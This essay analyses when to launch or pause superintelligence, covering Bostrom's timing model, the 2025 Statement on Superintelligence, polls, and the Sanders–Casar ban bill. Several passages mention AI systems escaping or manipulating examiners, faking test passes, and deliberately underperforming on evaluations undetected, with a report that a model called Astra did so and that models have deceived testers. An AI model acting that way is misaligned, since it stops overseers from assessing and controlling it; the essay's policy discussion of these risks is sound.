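Many people alive today would die during a halt as long as the one MIRI wants. Nick Bostrom, who has warned that worry about AI could go too far, counts those deaths as a harm of waiting. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), he asks when people should launch a superintelligence that might kill everyone but might also cure ageing.

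Bostrom answers from a person-affecting standpoint, which counts only the interests of people who already exist, so someone who might be born in 2100 has no weight. He treats this standpoint as one part of a larger question and doesn't claim that it is the right view of morality. He also writes that his results don't support any particular policy on their own.

### Surgery instead of Russian roulette

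Bostrom compares building superintelligence to heart surgery for a patient who will eventually die of heart failure without it. He prefers this to Russian roulette, the comparison Yampolskiy and others have used, because a person who declines to play roulette is safe. About 170,000 people die every day, and Bostrom thinks an aligned superintelligence could prevent most of those deaths by curing diseases and reversing ageing.

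Bostrom's first calculation leaves out timing. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. If medicine could hold everyone's yearly risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07%, they would live for another 1,400 years on average. If a launch had a 97% chance of killing everyone at once, the remaining 3% chance of 1,400 years would give an average of 42 years, slightly more than the 40 years people would have without a launch. By this measure, launching is better than never launching if the risk is below about 97%.

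People could also launch superintelligence later, after more safety research, so Bostrom weighs the fall in risk from each year of research against the deaths during that year. The table comes from the version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* he posted on the forum LessWrong, and shows the delays that would maximise the life expectancy of people now alive. The yearly falls in risk are relative, so a 10% fall takes a risk of 20% down to 18%.

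| Yearly fall in risk | Starting risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Never launch |
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 14.3 years | 35.5 years |
| 10% | Launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.9 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.9 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years |

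When research is very fast, most of the danger is gone within a couple of years. When it is very slow, people die waiting for little improvement, so a long delay makes sense only if the starting risk is very high. In the model, a permanent stop is best only when doom is nearly certain and research can't reduce the risk. Stop AI believes that nobody can ever make AGI safe. In this model, that would be a reason to launch immediately unless the risk was above 97%.

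### A simplified version

Rounder figures, used only for illustration, make the reasoning easier to follow. Suppose 0.75% of people die each year, a launch today would carry a 20% risk of killing everyone, and research cuts the remaining risk by a tenth each year. The first year of waiting lowers the risk from 20% to 18%. During that year 0.75% of people die, and an immediate launch would have had an 80% chance of saving them, so waiting means an expected loss of 0.6% of the population. The two-point reduction in risk is much larger than that loss, so waiting is well worth it.

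Each year of research removes a tenth of the remaining risk, so the reduction shrinks over time, but people go on dying at the same rate. After ten years, when the risk has fallen to about 7%, the gain from another year of research equals the loss from that year's deaths.

| Years waited | People still alive | Risk at launch | Chance that a person alive today survives both the wait and the launch |
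|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 20% | 80.0% |
| 5 | 96.3% | 11.8% | 84.9% |
| 10 | 92.7% | 7.0% | 86.3% |
| 15 | 89.3% | 4.1% | 85.6% |
| 30 | 79.8% | 0.8% | 79.1% |

Waiting thirty years would leave people slightly worse off than not waiting. If research never lowered the risk, waiting even one year would gain nothing, and people would have to choose between building now and never building.

For the same starting risk and rate of progress, Bostrom's own table gives a delay of eight months instead of ten years. The difference comes almost entirely from the death rate. He assumes a constant rate of 2.5% a year so that people live 40 more years on average. But 170,000 deaths a day is about 62 million a year, or roughly 0.75% of the world's population. The rate for people now alive will rise as they age, so Bostrom's figure is reasonable as an average over their lifetimes, but it is more than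 three times the actual rate for the next few years. Most of the delays in his table are shorter than two decades, so a model with realistic ages would probably favour waiting longer.

### Which assumptions carry the result

The 97% threshold depends mainly on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the 40 people already have, the threshold would fall to 33%. With a 20% risk that falls by a tenth each year, the best delay under Bostrom's formula would then be nearly eleven years instead of eight months.

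In November Bostrom told The a16z Show, a podcast, that a lifespan of 1,200 to 1,400 years might be a conservative estimate, but nobody has shown that anyone could live that long. IBTimes UK's *Former Oxford Philosopher Nick Bostrom Says AI Superintelligence Could Extend Human Lifespans* points out that neither the interview nor the paper offers clinical evidence. The figure is calculated by removing the effect of ageing from today's death rates. Still, people who think a superintelligence could easily kill everyone can't entirely dismiss its medical promise, since both depend on it being extraordinarily capable.

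The result also depends on how much people value distant years. At a discount rate of 3% a year, a life expectancy of 1,400 years is worth about 33 years, and one of 40 years is worth about 18. With those values, Bostrom's formula gives a threshold of about 44% instead of 97%. He also considers what happens if life after a launch is twice as good as life now, which favours an earlier launch, and if people are averse to risk, which favours a later one. With all three adjustments, a starting risk of 50% that falls by a tenth each year gives a wait of 8.4 years, after which people would launch with about a one-in-five chance that everyone dies.

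In the model, either everyone dies or everyone gets a long life. Several readers objected that the rich might keep the treatments for themselves, or that whoever controlled the AI might use it to dominate everyone else. Either possibility would make success worth less and strengthen the case for waiting.

A treatment for ageing developed without superintelligence would make waiting much less harmful. Bostrom writes that if people became confident that age-related decline would fall by 90% within five years, it might make sense to launch superintelligence in 50 years, because most of them would still expect to be alive then. One reader complained that he never estimates how likely this is. That likelihood matters for MIRI's plan, because biotechnology could continue during the halt and might reduce the number of people who died before it ended.

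### Where a pause does most good

Bostrom thinks the best time to pause is after developers have built AGI but before they deploy it widely. In one of his scenarios, AGI is five years away, and research lowers the risk by 5% a year until then. Once researchers can study the system and use it in their work, the risk falls at a yearly rate of 70% for about four months, then 25% for the following year. Progress then slows again. These sixteen months would remove nearly half the remaining risk, which would take almost thirteen years at the earlier rate.

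If the risk in this scenario starts at 50%, the best pause lasts 1.3 years and ends exactly when the fast progress does. If developers could also choose how soon to reach AGI, they should get there as quickly as possible and then take the same pause, an approach Bostrom summarizes as "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

This is close to the surgical pause of the 2023 debate, and the opposite of what PauseAI and MIRI want. The conclusion follows largely from the assumed rates of progress, which nobody has measured. The model also assumes that all the risk from AGI begins at launch, so a finished system still in the laboratory endangers nobody. Yudkowsky would reject that assumption. If a system could escape or manipulate the people examining it, the months after developers built it might be the most dangerous. Like any surgical pause, this one could last only as long as the leader's advantage,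 which Bostrom puts at a few months.

Bostrom's result on testing holds up better. In this version of the model, nobody knows at first how dangerous the system is, and researchers test it repeatedly as they improve it. A system with a 20% chance of causing catastrophe fails each test 20% of the time. In the five-year scenario, testing lengthens the average pause from 1.3 to 3.2 years and lowers the average risk at launch from 20% to 17%. In some other scenarios, it shortens the pause. Bostrom concludes that the decision to launch should depend on evidence rather than a fixed date, which is a good argument for restart conditions over a set term like six months. But he assumes that a dangerous system can't fake a pass.

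### Imposing the gamble on other people

Unlike an operation that a patient agrees to for herself, the launch of a superintelligence would affect everyone, including people who don't want it. Bostrom accepts that their interests conflict, because the old and the sick have less time to wait. In the simplified example, someone with a 10% chance of dying each year would do best with an immediate launch, while a healthy young adult would want to wait much longer than ten years. Bostrom says that giving extra weight to the worst-off would generally favour an earlier launch. It would favour a later one if people who reached seventy were thought to have already had a full life, but he rejects that view because people restored to youthful health would have plenty to live for.

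People don't always want what is good for them according to the model. In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom finds the case for accelerating AI abhorrent in present circumstances. He is 58 and worries that AI could kill him before he reaches 65.

In the comments on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the researcher Jan Kulveit objected that Bostrom's analysis leaves out existing people's own preferences. They may want the world not to end, or want to live in a world they understand, and a sum of healthy years captures neither wish. Bostrom replied that someone can analyse the consequences of an operation and still leave the decision to the patient. His reply defends the analysis, but it doesn't show that anyone has permission to develop superintelligence.

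Most moral codes treat killing as worse than failing to save. If a launch goes wrong, its developers will have killed billions of people who never agreed to it, whereas if a halt delays a cure, disease kills people whom developers might have saved. One commenter objected that a government that forcibly stopped medical progress would be more like a gunman preventing a surgeon from operating. But few people would blame a regulator for stopping an operation that had a one-in-five chance of killing everyone else in the hospital.

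The argument from consent doesn't necessarily support a permanent stop. Requiring everyone's consent to any risk would forbid superintelligence forever, but it would also forbid aeroplanes from flying over houses. A more workable rule might allow a small risk with broad public support, though it would still rule out most of the launches Bostrom's model favours.

### Future generations

The most obvious objection to the model is that it ignores everyone who hasn't been born. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, was confident that politicians would call it a catastrophe if everyone became infertile, even if everyone alive still lived full, happy lives. Bostrom replied that governments, judging by how they spend money, care far more about their current citizens than about future people. Both could be right, because people can put their own interests first and still be horrified by the end of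 humanity.

Even a modest concern for future people makes the wait much longer. Another commenter reran the model assuming that people would give up 10% of their life expectancy for the sake of future generations. For a 20% risk that falls by a tenth each year, the wait rose from eight months to 11 years. People would still expect to live for about 1,000 years, and the risk at launch would fall from about 19% to 6%.

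If future people count equally, delay does very little harm compared with extinction. Suppose civilisation could last a million years. A century's delay would use up one ten-thousandth of that time, while lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth a hundred times as much. As Bostrom notes, he showed in 2003 that even very long delays can be worthwhile on this view if they make extinction less likely.

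The delay still can't be unlimited, because of the other dangers Bostrom raised in 2023. McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, also weighs these against the risk from AI. If everything other than AI has a 0.1% chance each year of ending civilisation, and the risk from AI again starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, waiting would reduce the overall risk until the risk from AI was about 1%, after nearly thirty years. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, was surprised at how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and warned that selfish actors should be willing to accept a higher risk.

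A permanent stop is much worse on this view, because people would never get the benefits that a delay only postpones. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), Bostrom counted permanent stagnation as an existential catastrophe alongside extinction. He meant a future in which humanity survives but never develops anything close to the technology it could have. A permanent ban on superintelligence might qualify, even if nobody died because of it.

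Whether a halt is worthwhile therefore depends heavily on the chance that it never ends. In the simplified example, a ten-year halt lowers the risk of extinction from 20% to 7%. If a permanent stop were as bad as extinction, the halt would be worth it only if its chance of becoming permanent was below about 14%. If a future without superintelligence were half as good as a future with safe superintelligence, the limit would rise to about 30%. *Bostrom Goes Unheard* puts the chance that people would pause AI and keep it paused indefinitely at between 1% and 10%, though the chance would be higher once a halt had begun.

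Bostrom suggests one way a stop could become permanent without anyone intending it. People might sincerely plan to launch on a certain date but, when the day came, prefer to wait a little longer, like a swimmer who keeps putting off getting into cold water. He expects competition between developers to prevent this in most cases. He is more worried about an international body with broad control over the timing, which is what PauseAI and MIRI propose.

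### A good future without superintelligence

Opponents of superintelligence can answer that, without it, scientists could still go on curing diseases with help from narrower AI, and people could become wiser and better at governing themselves. One commenter on Bostrom's paper wanted humans to become more capable instead of "handing the world to some aliens". Another pointed out that many people, religious or not, see the pursuit of immortality as hubris and might dislike a transformed world almost as much as the end of humanity.

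How much risk is worth taking depends on how good a future without superintelligence would be. If it were 90% as good as a future with a safe superintelligence, a launch would be worthwhile only if the risk of doom were below 10%. If it were 1% as good, any risk below 99% would be acceptable. Someone who adds up the wellbeing of everyone who might ever live may favour the lower figure, because a superintelligence could help people settle other galaxies. Someone who mainly wants people to live well and run their own affairs may think a future without superintelligence is better than any future with it, so no risk is worth taking.

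A future without superintelligence would not be stagnant if it included scientific progress and people who were glad to live in it. But civilisation would still have to survive other dangers. If these had a 0.1% chance of destroying it each year, it would have only a 37% chance of lasting a thousand years, so people would need to reduce them without a superintelligence's help. The smarter people MIRI hopes for might manage this.

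The commenter who wanted humans to become more capable thought people should perhaps do without AGI forever but remain able to reconsider together. If people changed their minds after three hundred years, future generations would have lost very little. Even a permanent ban might do them no more harm than that, as long as people who wanted to repeal it still could.

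## The 2025 Statement on Superintelligence: a ban with two conditions for lifting it

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which had called for a six-month pause in 2023, published a one-sentence statement with no time limit. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that the work "will be done safely and controllably" and there is "strong public buy-in". When the blogger Zvi wrote about it in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, it had 32,214 signatories, and the Center for AI Safety later put the number above 50,000. The signatories included the AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, five Nobel laureates, the right-wing broadcaster Steve Bannon and President Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice.

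The ban is much narrower than PauseAI's or MIRI's, because companies could keep training larger models until one might plausibly be a superintelligence. Zvi, who signed, points out that anyone who thinks superintelligence is years away should expect the ban to change little before then. How soon the ban would apply depends on how superintelligence is defined. The statement's preamble describes AI that outperforms all humans at "essentially all" cognitive tasks, but the Future of Life Institute wrote "most" in its press release. A system that beat every lawyer, programmer and mathematician but couldn't run a business might be banned only under the press release's definition.

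The ban continues unless someone decides to lift it. It might continue even after both conditions are met, because the statement only forbids lifting it before then. A government could accept that the scientists agreed and the public approved, keep the ban for some other reason, and still be doing what the signatories asked.

### Who would measure a scientific consensus

The drafters did not specify who would judge whether either condition had been met, or what threshold would apply. A government could survey AI researchers, but many of them work for the developers. Max Tegmark, an MIT professor and the institute's president, would rather rely on people with no money at stake. In Shapira's *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball*, a podcast debate about the statement, Tegmark proposed a regulator like America's Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Companies would submit figures on harms and benefits, and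 independent experts would decide whether the benefits were greater. A committee is easier to run than a survey of a whole field, but it could approve a system that half the field thought was dangerous.

Counting opinions could also mislead. Suppose 90% of experts put the chance of catastrophe at 0.1% and the other 10% put it at 50%. The average estimate would be about 5%, even though that level of agreement would be a strong consensus on most scientific questions. Whoever judged the consensus would need to know how worried the dissenters were, and why.

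The statement also uses the wording "will be done safely", so scientists would have to predict what developers would do, including whether they would follow a safe method while racing a competitor. Future of Life Institute's *AI Principles* (2026), a later poll for the institute, uses "can be done safely". That condition is easier to satisfy, because scientists might agree that a safe method existed and still doubt that any company would use it properly.

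### Who would measure public consent

The Statement on Superintelligence doesn't specify which public has to approve. The institute published an American poll with it, though a failure would affect people in every country. PauseAI's plan at least gives other countries a veto. A government could measure approval by holding a referendum or by requiring a set majority in several polls, and the two methods might give different results.

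Developers would also have a good reason to advertise. Daniel Kokotajlo, who signed the statement, remembers hearing at OpenAI that the company needed to "sell the public on AGI" or people would be angry and stop it from being built. Support won by a marketing campaign would presumably still count as buy-in. If people changed their minds after a superintelligence was built, they might not be able to withdraw it.

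One of Zvi's readers asked whether any technology, from fire to mobile phones, had ever met both conditions, and suspected that the conditions were an excuse to stop AI more or less forever. People usually come to accept a technology by using it, which they can't safely do with superintelligence, but they sometimes support one earlier. In 1954, American parents volunteered more than a million children for trials of the polio vaccine before anyone knew how well it worked.

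### If only one condition were met

If scientists agreed that a design was safe but the public still didn't want it, perhaps because of jobs, the ban would stay. This possibility worries Dean Ball, who helped write President Trump's AI Action Plan and argued against Tegmark in the debate. He said he wouldn't be particularly concerned if the Supreme Court voted on whether each new model was likely to take over the world. But he thought a panel that included union representatives and had a duty to consider jobs might well block a model that did a great deal of good. The public buy-in condition would let voters do the same. Whether that is a fault depends on whether people are entitled to refuse a safe technology, as towns often refuse safe airports.

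The ban would also stay if the public wanted superintelligence but scientists were divided. Voters who hoped for cures, or feared that a rival country was about to build it first, would have to wait for researchers to resolve their disagreement. A government would probably find the ban harder to maintain in this case, because it depends on voters rather than scientists to stay in office.

The two conditions may often be met together. In the institute's 2025 poll, international scientific organisations were the most popular choice to decide whether and how developers should build advanced AI, so many people might approve once the scientists did.

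### Signatories who expect different endings

In his comment on the statement, Bengio discusses how "to safely advance toward superintelligence", which he thinks requires designing systems that are incapable of harming people. The actor Stephen Fry sees no need to pursue superintelligence. Johnnie Moore, an evangelical leader, calls building it immoral, completely unnecessary and too dangerous. Safety research couldn't resolve his moral objection, but Moore could sign without contradicting himself because the statement doesn't oblige anyone to lift the ban, even if its conditions are met.

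Nate Soares of MIRI, who thinks people should use a long halt to make themselves more intelligent, also supported the statement. According to Zvi, Soares would have written it differently but didn't want to let small differences get in the way. Zvi felt the same. He would accept a very low but nonzero risk, a more attainable standard than many of his fellow signatories might want.

Tegmark said in the debate that the vagueness was deliberate. People agreed that child pornography should be illegal before lawyers had settled the definitions, and he hoped that broad agreement on superintelligence would likewise lead experts to work out the details. He had talked to many of the first signatories, and their reasons varied. Mike Mullen, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, feared losing control of a superintelligence, which he saw as a threat to national security. Bannon didn't want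 American workers to depend on handouts, and some religious leaders thought superintelligence would harm human dignity.

Good evidence that superintelligence could be controlled might satisfy Mullen, but it would do little to persuade Bannon. The signatures are therefore strong evidence that people with very different politics oppose building superintelligence now, but weak evidence of how many would ever agree to it. The coalition might split if scientists announced that they had solved the control problem.

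### Ball's objection: nobody can show it is safe without building it

Ball told the blogger Scott Alexander that he would have stayed silent if the statement had simply said that people should never build superintelligence. He objected to waiting for proof of safety. This surprised Kokotajlo, who had assumed the drafters added that condition to win over people like Ball.

Ball thinks that to find out whether superintelligence is safe, researchers have to build "at least big parts of it" and study them in a constrained setting, rather than speculate. A ban on development would presumably forbid this. If governments enforced the ban strictly, nobody could collect the evidence needed to lift it, so it would in effect be permanent. If they let one approved group do the research, that group would have a monopoly, perhaps as part of a global government cartel. Ball stressed the monopoly more than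 the delay, and his worst fear about AI is tyranny.

Tegmark answered that companies in other industries make a safety case first. He said the builder of a nuclear reactor must show before construction starts that the risk of a meltdown is low enough. This comparison doesn't help him much, because engineers calculate that risk from the failure rates of pumps and valves, which they know from long experience. Medicines fit Ball's argument better than Tegmark's, since a company makes a drug and gives it to volunteers before the FDA decides whether to approve it.

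Ball made a similar point about aeroplanes. Regulators ask for facts about a plane's parts, such as the chemistry of a turbine blade, rather than proof that it will never crash. He asked what the equivalent facts would be for a system that can do almost anything. Tegmark would list the outcomes that society won't accept and leave companies to find ways to prevent them. That would give companies a clear target, but we still wouldn't know whether any of them could meet it.

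Scientists can sometimes use theory to settle a question before anyone builds the device. Before the first atomic test in 1945, physicists calculated that the explosion wouldn't ignite the atmosphere, and they were right. But in 1954 their successors expected a hydrogen bomb called Castle Bravo to yield about six megatons, and it yielded fifteen because they had misjudged how one form of lithium would behave. Both groups understood their devices far better than anyone now understands a large neural network. Theory could in principle produce the scientific consensus on safety that the statement requires, but alignment researchers would first need a much better theory than they have now.

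**Evidence from weaker systems.** Because the ban covers only superintelligence, researchers could study far more capable models than PauseAI or MIRI would allow. They could test whether methods that work on one generation still work on the next, as in Anthropic's experiment with a weaker model training a slightly stronger one. They still couldn't observe how a system behaves once it can overpower them.

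Developers could approach that point in small steps, predicting each time how the next model would behave and stopping if a prediction was wrong. But a method that failed a quarter of the time would still have about a one in eighteen chance of getting ten predictions in a row right, so ten successes can't rule out such a method with much confidence. To be about 95% confident that the failure rate was below 1%, developers would need roughly 300 successes in a row. Even that assumes the last step is like the earlier ones, which Yudkowsky denies.

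Ball is right that the decisive test can come only after the ban has been lifted or someone gets an exemption. But the condition is a scientific consensus, and scientists might reach one if a good theory had correctly predicted the behaviour of a long series of weaker systems. So the condition doesn't logically amount to a permanent ban, though anyone who doubts such a theory is possible should still expect the ban to last indefinitely.

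Tegmark's suggestions in the debate were milder than the statement. He said he would be happy to start with one light requirement. Before launching a system, a company would have to make a good quantitative case that it would not overthrow the American government. The company could build and test the system before making that case, which largely answers Ball's objection. But the requirement would regulate release, whereas the statement would ban development, and it would not protect against a system that escaped from the laboratory. Any company could apply, so there need not be a monopoly, but several companies might then own systems close to superintelligence. Ball remarked at the end that Tegmark had spent little time defending the ban itself.

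### "Not until safe" and "never" in the 2025 poll

The institute announced that 64% of Americans thought nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe and controllable, and that only 5% supported the status quo. The figures come from Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), an online survey of 2,000 American adults conducted between 29 September and 5 October 2025. The firm weighted the sample to match the national population and reported a margin of error of 2.2 points.

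Respondents read that superhuman AI would "significantly exceed the best human performance across virtually all cognitive tasks", with examples such as designing better AI systems. They also read that companies intended to build it, supporters expected enormous benefits and critics warned of extreme risks. The 64% combines two separate answers, "never" and "not until safe". Bryson Gillette reports that 30% thought developers should never build superhuman AI, so about 34% would allow it after confirmation that it can be controlled and made safe. The survey asked the same question about expert-level AI, meaning autonomous systems as good as skilled human experts at a wide range of tasks. Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) gives the split for those systems.

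| Respondents' position | Expert-level AI | Superhuman AI |
|---|---|---|
| Never develop it | 17% | 30% |
| Develop it only once it is confirmed safe | 40% | about 34% |
| Ambiguous | 22% | 16% |
| Develop it through normal business processes, or as quickly as possible | 17% | 16% |

The press release therefore describes all 64% as wanting to wait for scientific agreement, although nearly half of them rejected superhuman AI outright. If none of those who rejected it changed their minds, support for superintelligence could never exceed 70%. That might meet a two-thirds approval requirement, but not a three-quarters one.

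The 5% figure covers only those who wanted development "as quickly as possible". Roughly another 11% wanted it to go ahead through normal business processes, which many people would also call the status quo. When Tegmark claims that 95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence, he counts this 11%, along with everyone who was ambiguous or unsure, as opponents of a race.

In the same survey, 73% supported slow, heavily regulated development and 64% supported an immediate pause until safety was proven. At least 37% must have supported both, although development can't be slow and paused at the same time. Many respondents may have wanted more caution and supported whatever form of it the pollster offered.

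Among people who scored high on a quiz about what AI can already do, 72% chose "never" or "not until safe" for superhuman AI, compared with 49% of those who scored low. A better-informed public might therefore be harder to persuade to accept superhuman AI, though the quiz included AI's ability to deceive people and to resist being shut down, so a high score partly reflects having heard bad news about AI.

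### How wording moves the 2026 polls

Later polls produced very different levels of support for a halt. In February 2026 the institute tested a sentence close to its own statement. In June, pollsters for the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) offered voters the same temporary ban against two different alternatives. Blaze Media's *Poll* (2026) reports a September survey for Politico, and Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* reports one by Data for Progress from the same month. The news site El Balad's *86% من الأمريكيين يؤيدون فرض معايير سلامة مستقلة على شركات الذكاء الاصطناعي* covers a Quinnipiac University poll from the autumn.

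| Source | What people chose between | Share for the halt |
|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute, 1,004 likely voters | Agreeing or disagreeing with a ban on superintelligence until there is scientific consensus and strong public support | 69% |
| AI Policy Institute, 1,007 likely voters | A ban on systems more powerful than today's until research proves them safe, or no regulation | 63% |
| AI Policy Institute, same voters | The same ban, or mandatory safety standards | 21% |
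| Blaze Media, 2,064 adults | Pausing AI development, or continuing | 48% |
| Common Dreams, over 1,300 likely voters | Supporting or opposing a temporary pause on advanced AI together with a permanent ban on superintelligence | 68% |
| El Balad | Pausing until safety can be assessed, slowing down, keeping the present pace, or speeding up | 30% |

The June poll offers the clearest comparison, as support for the ban fell by 42 points when voters could choose safety standards instead. The gap between 48% and 30% in the autumn may have a similar cause, since 47% of Quinnipiac's respondents chose to slow down, an option Politico's poll apparently didn't offer. But those two surveys used different samples at different times, so the wording may not explain the whole gap.

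In the June poll, 82% also agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can demonstrate control. Two-thirds of the same voters preferred standards to a ban on anything more powerful than today's systems, so at least 48% held both views. A voter can consistently want companies to continue for now, under rules, and to stop before superintelligence, which is close to the statement's position.

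Respondents to the questions in the table could not choose between "not yet" and "never" for superintelligence. A voter who liked the pause in the Data for Progress question but not the permanent ban had to accept or reject both. In the February poll, someone who wanted a permanent ban on superintelligence would probably have agreed with a ban that might end, because disagreeing would have looked like support for building it. The 2025 survey is therefore still the best evidence on how the public divides between the two.

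*Will AI harm humans?* (2026), a CBS News survey of 2,051 adults in September, found that most wanted AI development to slow down but very few wanted to stop AI as a whole. In a University of Wisconsin–Madison survey (2026), 49.5% disagreed that creating AI would be wrong regardless of the benefits. Since 30% would never allow superhuman AI, support for a ban seems to depend at least as much on what the pollster proposes to ban as on how long the ban would last.

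Less is known about experts' views, even though one of the two conditions depends on them. Tech Brew (2025) reported a survey of AI researchers in which four in ten said nobody should develop AI as quickly as possible, while 29% favoured doing so. The four in ten could include both people who want to go a little slower and people who want to stop forever.

A government could probably find a poll question that showed strong public buy-in, or one that didn't, depending on whether it wanted to lift the ban. Legislators who borrow the statement's conditions would do well to set the question and the required majority at the start, before anyone knows which answer they will want.

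## Bills in the United States and Britain: a permanent ban beside a temporary pause

Sanders and Casar's Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would ban superintelligence permanently, so neither a scientific consensus nor public support would lift the ban. The bill would also pause other advanced AI until a new regulator was ready. Sanders announced it on 3 September 2026 and introduced it with Casar on 23 September. According to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), he was the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban on superintelligence. In Britain, the Labour MP Alex Sobel also introduced a bill to ban superintelligence that month.

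### What the American bill would do

The ban would apply to anyone who develops, deploys, acquires or distributes a superintelligence, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*. The pause would apply to systems trained with 10²⁵ operations or more. Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, reports that the pause would start at once and end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules.

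A company would then need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. It would have to submit a plan before starting development and get final approval before releasing the system to the public, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Officials would check for dangerous capabilities throughout the system's life and could order the company to disconnect the system from the internet, modify it or disable it.

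People who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, which Sanders and Casar compare to the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Recklessness would be enough, so prosecutors wouldn't have to prove that an executive meant to build a superintelligence. Companies would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* describes as forced dissolution, and could also forfeit the intellectual property involved.

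A compute threshold set in a statute stays the same until Congress amends it, unless the statute lets a regulator adjust it. A fixed threshold would cover more models every year, but a department with the power to raise the threshold could end much of the pause without approving any system.

### A pause that ends when a regulator exists

PauseAI and MIRI want people to learn how to make AI safe before work resumes. Sanders and Casar would have the government set up an institution first, which is much easier to check. Officials can tell whether a department has staff and rules, but there is no agreed way to tell whether alignment is solved.

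The pause could be short. Congress created the Department of Homeland Security in November 2002, and it was running by the following March. It started that quickly mainly because it took over 22 existing agencies. A Department of Artificial Intelligence would have to recruit specialists whom AI companies pay far more, and federal rules often take more than a year to write.

The pause could also last much longer than the sponsors intend. Congress created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau in 2010, but Republican senators who objected to its powers blocked the confirmation of a director until July 2013. If senators did the same to a secretary of AI, the pause would continue under a strict reading of "fully staffed." Large departments always have some vacancies, so companies and the government might end up in court over how many the law allows.

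Businesses that dislike regulation usually benefit when a regulator isn't ready. Under this pause, however, AI companies couldn't resume work until their regulator was ready, so they would have good reason to lobby for a department that opened quickly and wrote lenient rules. People who wanted AI stopped for good would have a reason to obstruct the department.

The president would also have a lot of influence, because the president can fire cabinet secretaries at will. A president who disliked the pause could appoint a secretary to write a few permissive rules and end it within months, while one who wanted a permanent halt could leave the department unfinished. Neither would have to consider what alignment researchers had found.

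The rules are meant to ensure that companies develop and deploy AI safely, so safety would come up again whenever a company applied for a charter. A board of experts would help, but it could only give advice. If the department demanded something close to proof of safety, it might refuse every application, and the halt would continue in practice after the pause had officially ended. If it demanded little evidence, developers could resume with alignment no better understood than before.

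The sponsors can be somewhat lenient here because the permanent ban is meant to cover the most dangerous systems. That works only if officials can tell when a licensed system is getting close to what the ban covers.

### Where the pause stops and the ban begins

The sponsors haven't consistently described the systems their bill would ban. The summary they published on 3 September differs from the press release Sen. Bernie Sanders' office issued that day, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*. Their 23 September release, carried in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, differs from both. Casar gave another version in an interview excerpted in Grabien's *Dem Rep. Casar*.

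| Source | What the ban would cover |
|---|---|
| Sanders and Casar, summary of 3 September | AI that matches or exceeds human performance across a broad range of tasks, or needs only easy changes to do so, and AI able to disempower humanity |
| Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, 3 September | AI that surpasses human intelligence, could overthrow governments, or has dangerous abilities such as subverting shutdown commands |
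| Orlando Advocate, release of 23 September | AI that exceeds human performance across most domains, or could destroy or disempower humanity |
| Grabien, Casar's interview | AI so powerful that people can't control it or turn it off |

Stan's account of the bill text most closely matches the release of 23 September. The difference between matching people and exceeding them could decide whether a current product is legal. Axios reports that OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, and that its president, Greg Brockman, said it might be powerful enough to qualify as AGI. If he was right, a ban using the summary's definition could have covered Astra on the day it came out. The later wording gives companies more room, but perhaps not much, since OpenAI's definition of AGI requires a system to outperform people at most economically valuable work.

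Neither the summary nor the later release specifies which people a system has to outperform. Suppose officials test a system on 100 kinds of cognitive task, and it does better than the average adult on 90 of them but better than the best specialist on only 20. It exceeds human performance across most domains if the standard is the average adult, but falls far short if the standard is the best specialist.

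Casar's version differs more fundamentally, because it depends on whether people can control the system. If alignment researchers learned to control a system far cleverer than any person, it would fall outside that definition, and companies could build it legally. Under the wording about human performance, the same system would stay banned however reliably it obeyed. Casar was probably simplifying for an interview, but safety research could satisfy someone who wants a ban because AI is uncontrollable, and not someone who wants machines never to surpass people.

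A licensed system could also gradually become a banned one, because developers can keep improving a model after its main training run. A model might beat people at 45 of the 100 tasks when the department approves it, and two years of small improvements might take it to 55, a majority, without any large training run to alert the regulator. The count would also depend on how officials divided the tasks. If they treated law as ten domains instead of one, a model that was good at law could reach a majority without changing.

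The department would have to supervise the destruction of any superintelligence. If an official found that a licensed model had exceeded the limit, a product that millions of people might rely on would have to be destroyed, so she would be under great pressure to find that it hadn't. Companies would want their models to score just below the limit, and OpenAI's tests have already shown that Astra can deliberately do badly on an evaluation without being caught.

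The bill has some protection against drift. According to Roll Call, it also bans systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", such as the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive people, or to modify their own functions. But a strict ban on deception would be a problem for existing models, some of which have deceived their testers. If the department applied the ban literally, it might never be able to license anything more capable than today's systems, and the pause would have no practical end.

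The sponsors' summary suggests a milder approach, in which officials would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities and leave the rest of the system in place. Stan likewise describes a system's ability to change its own functions as a warning sign. The milder approach would let companies keep their licences if they could reliably remove abilities such as deception, but nobody yet knows how to do that.

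### The data-centre moratorium

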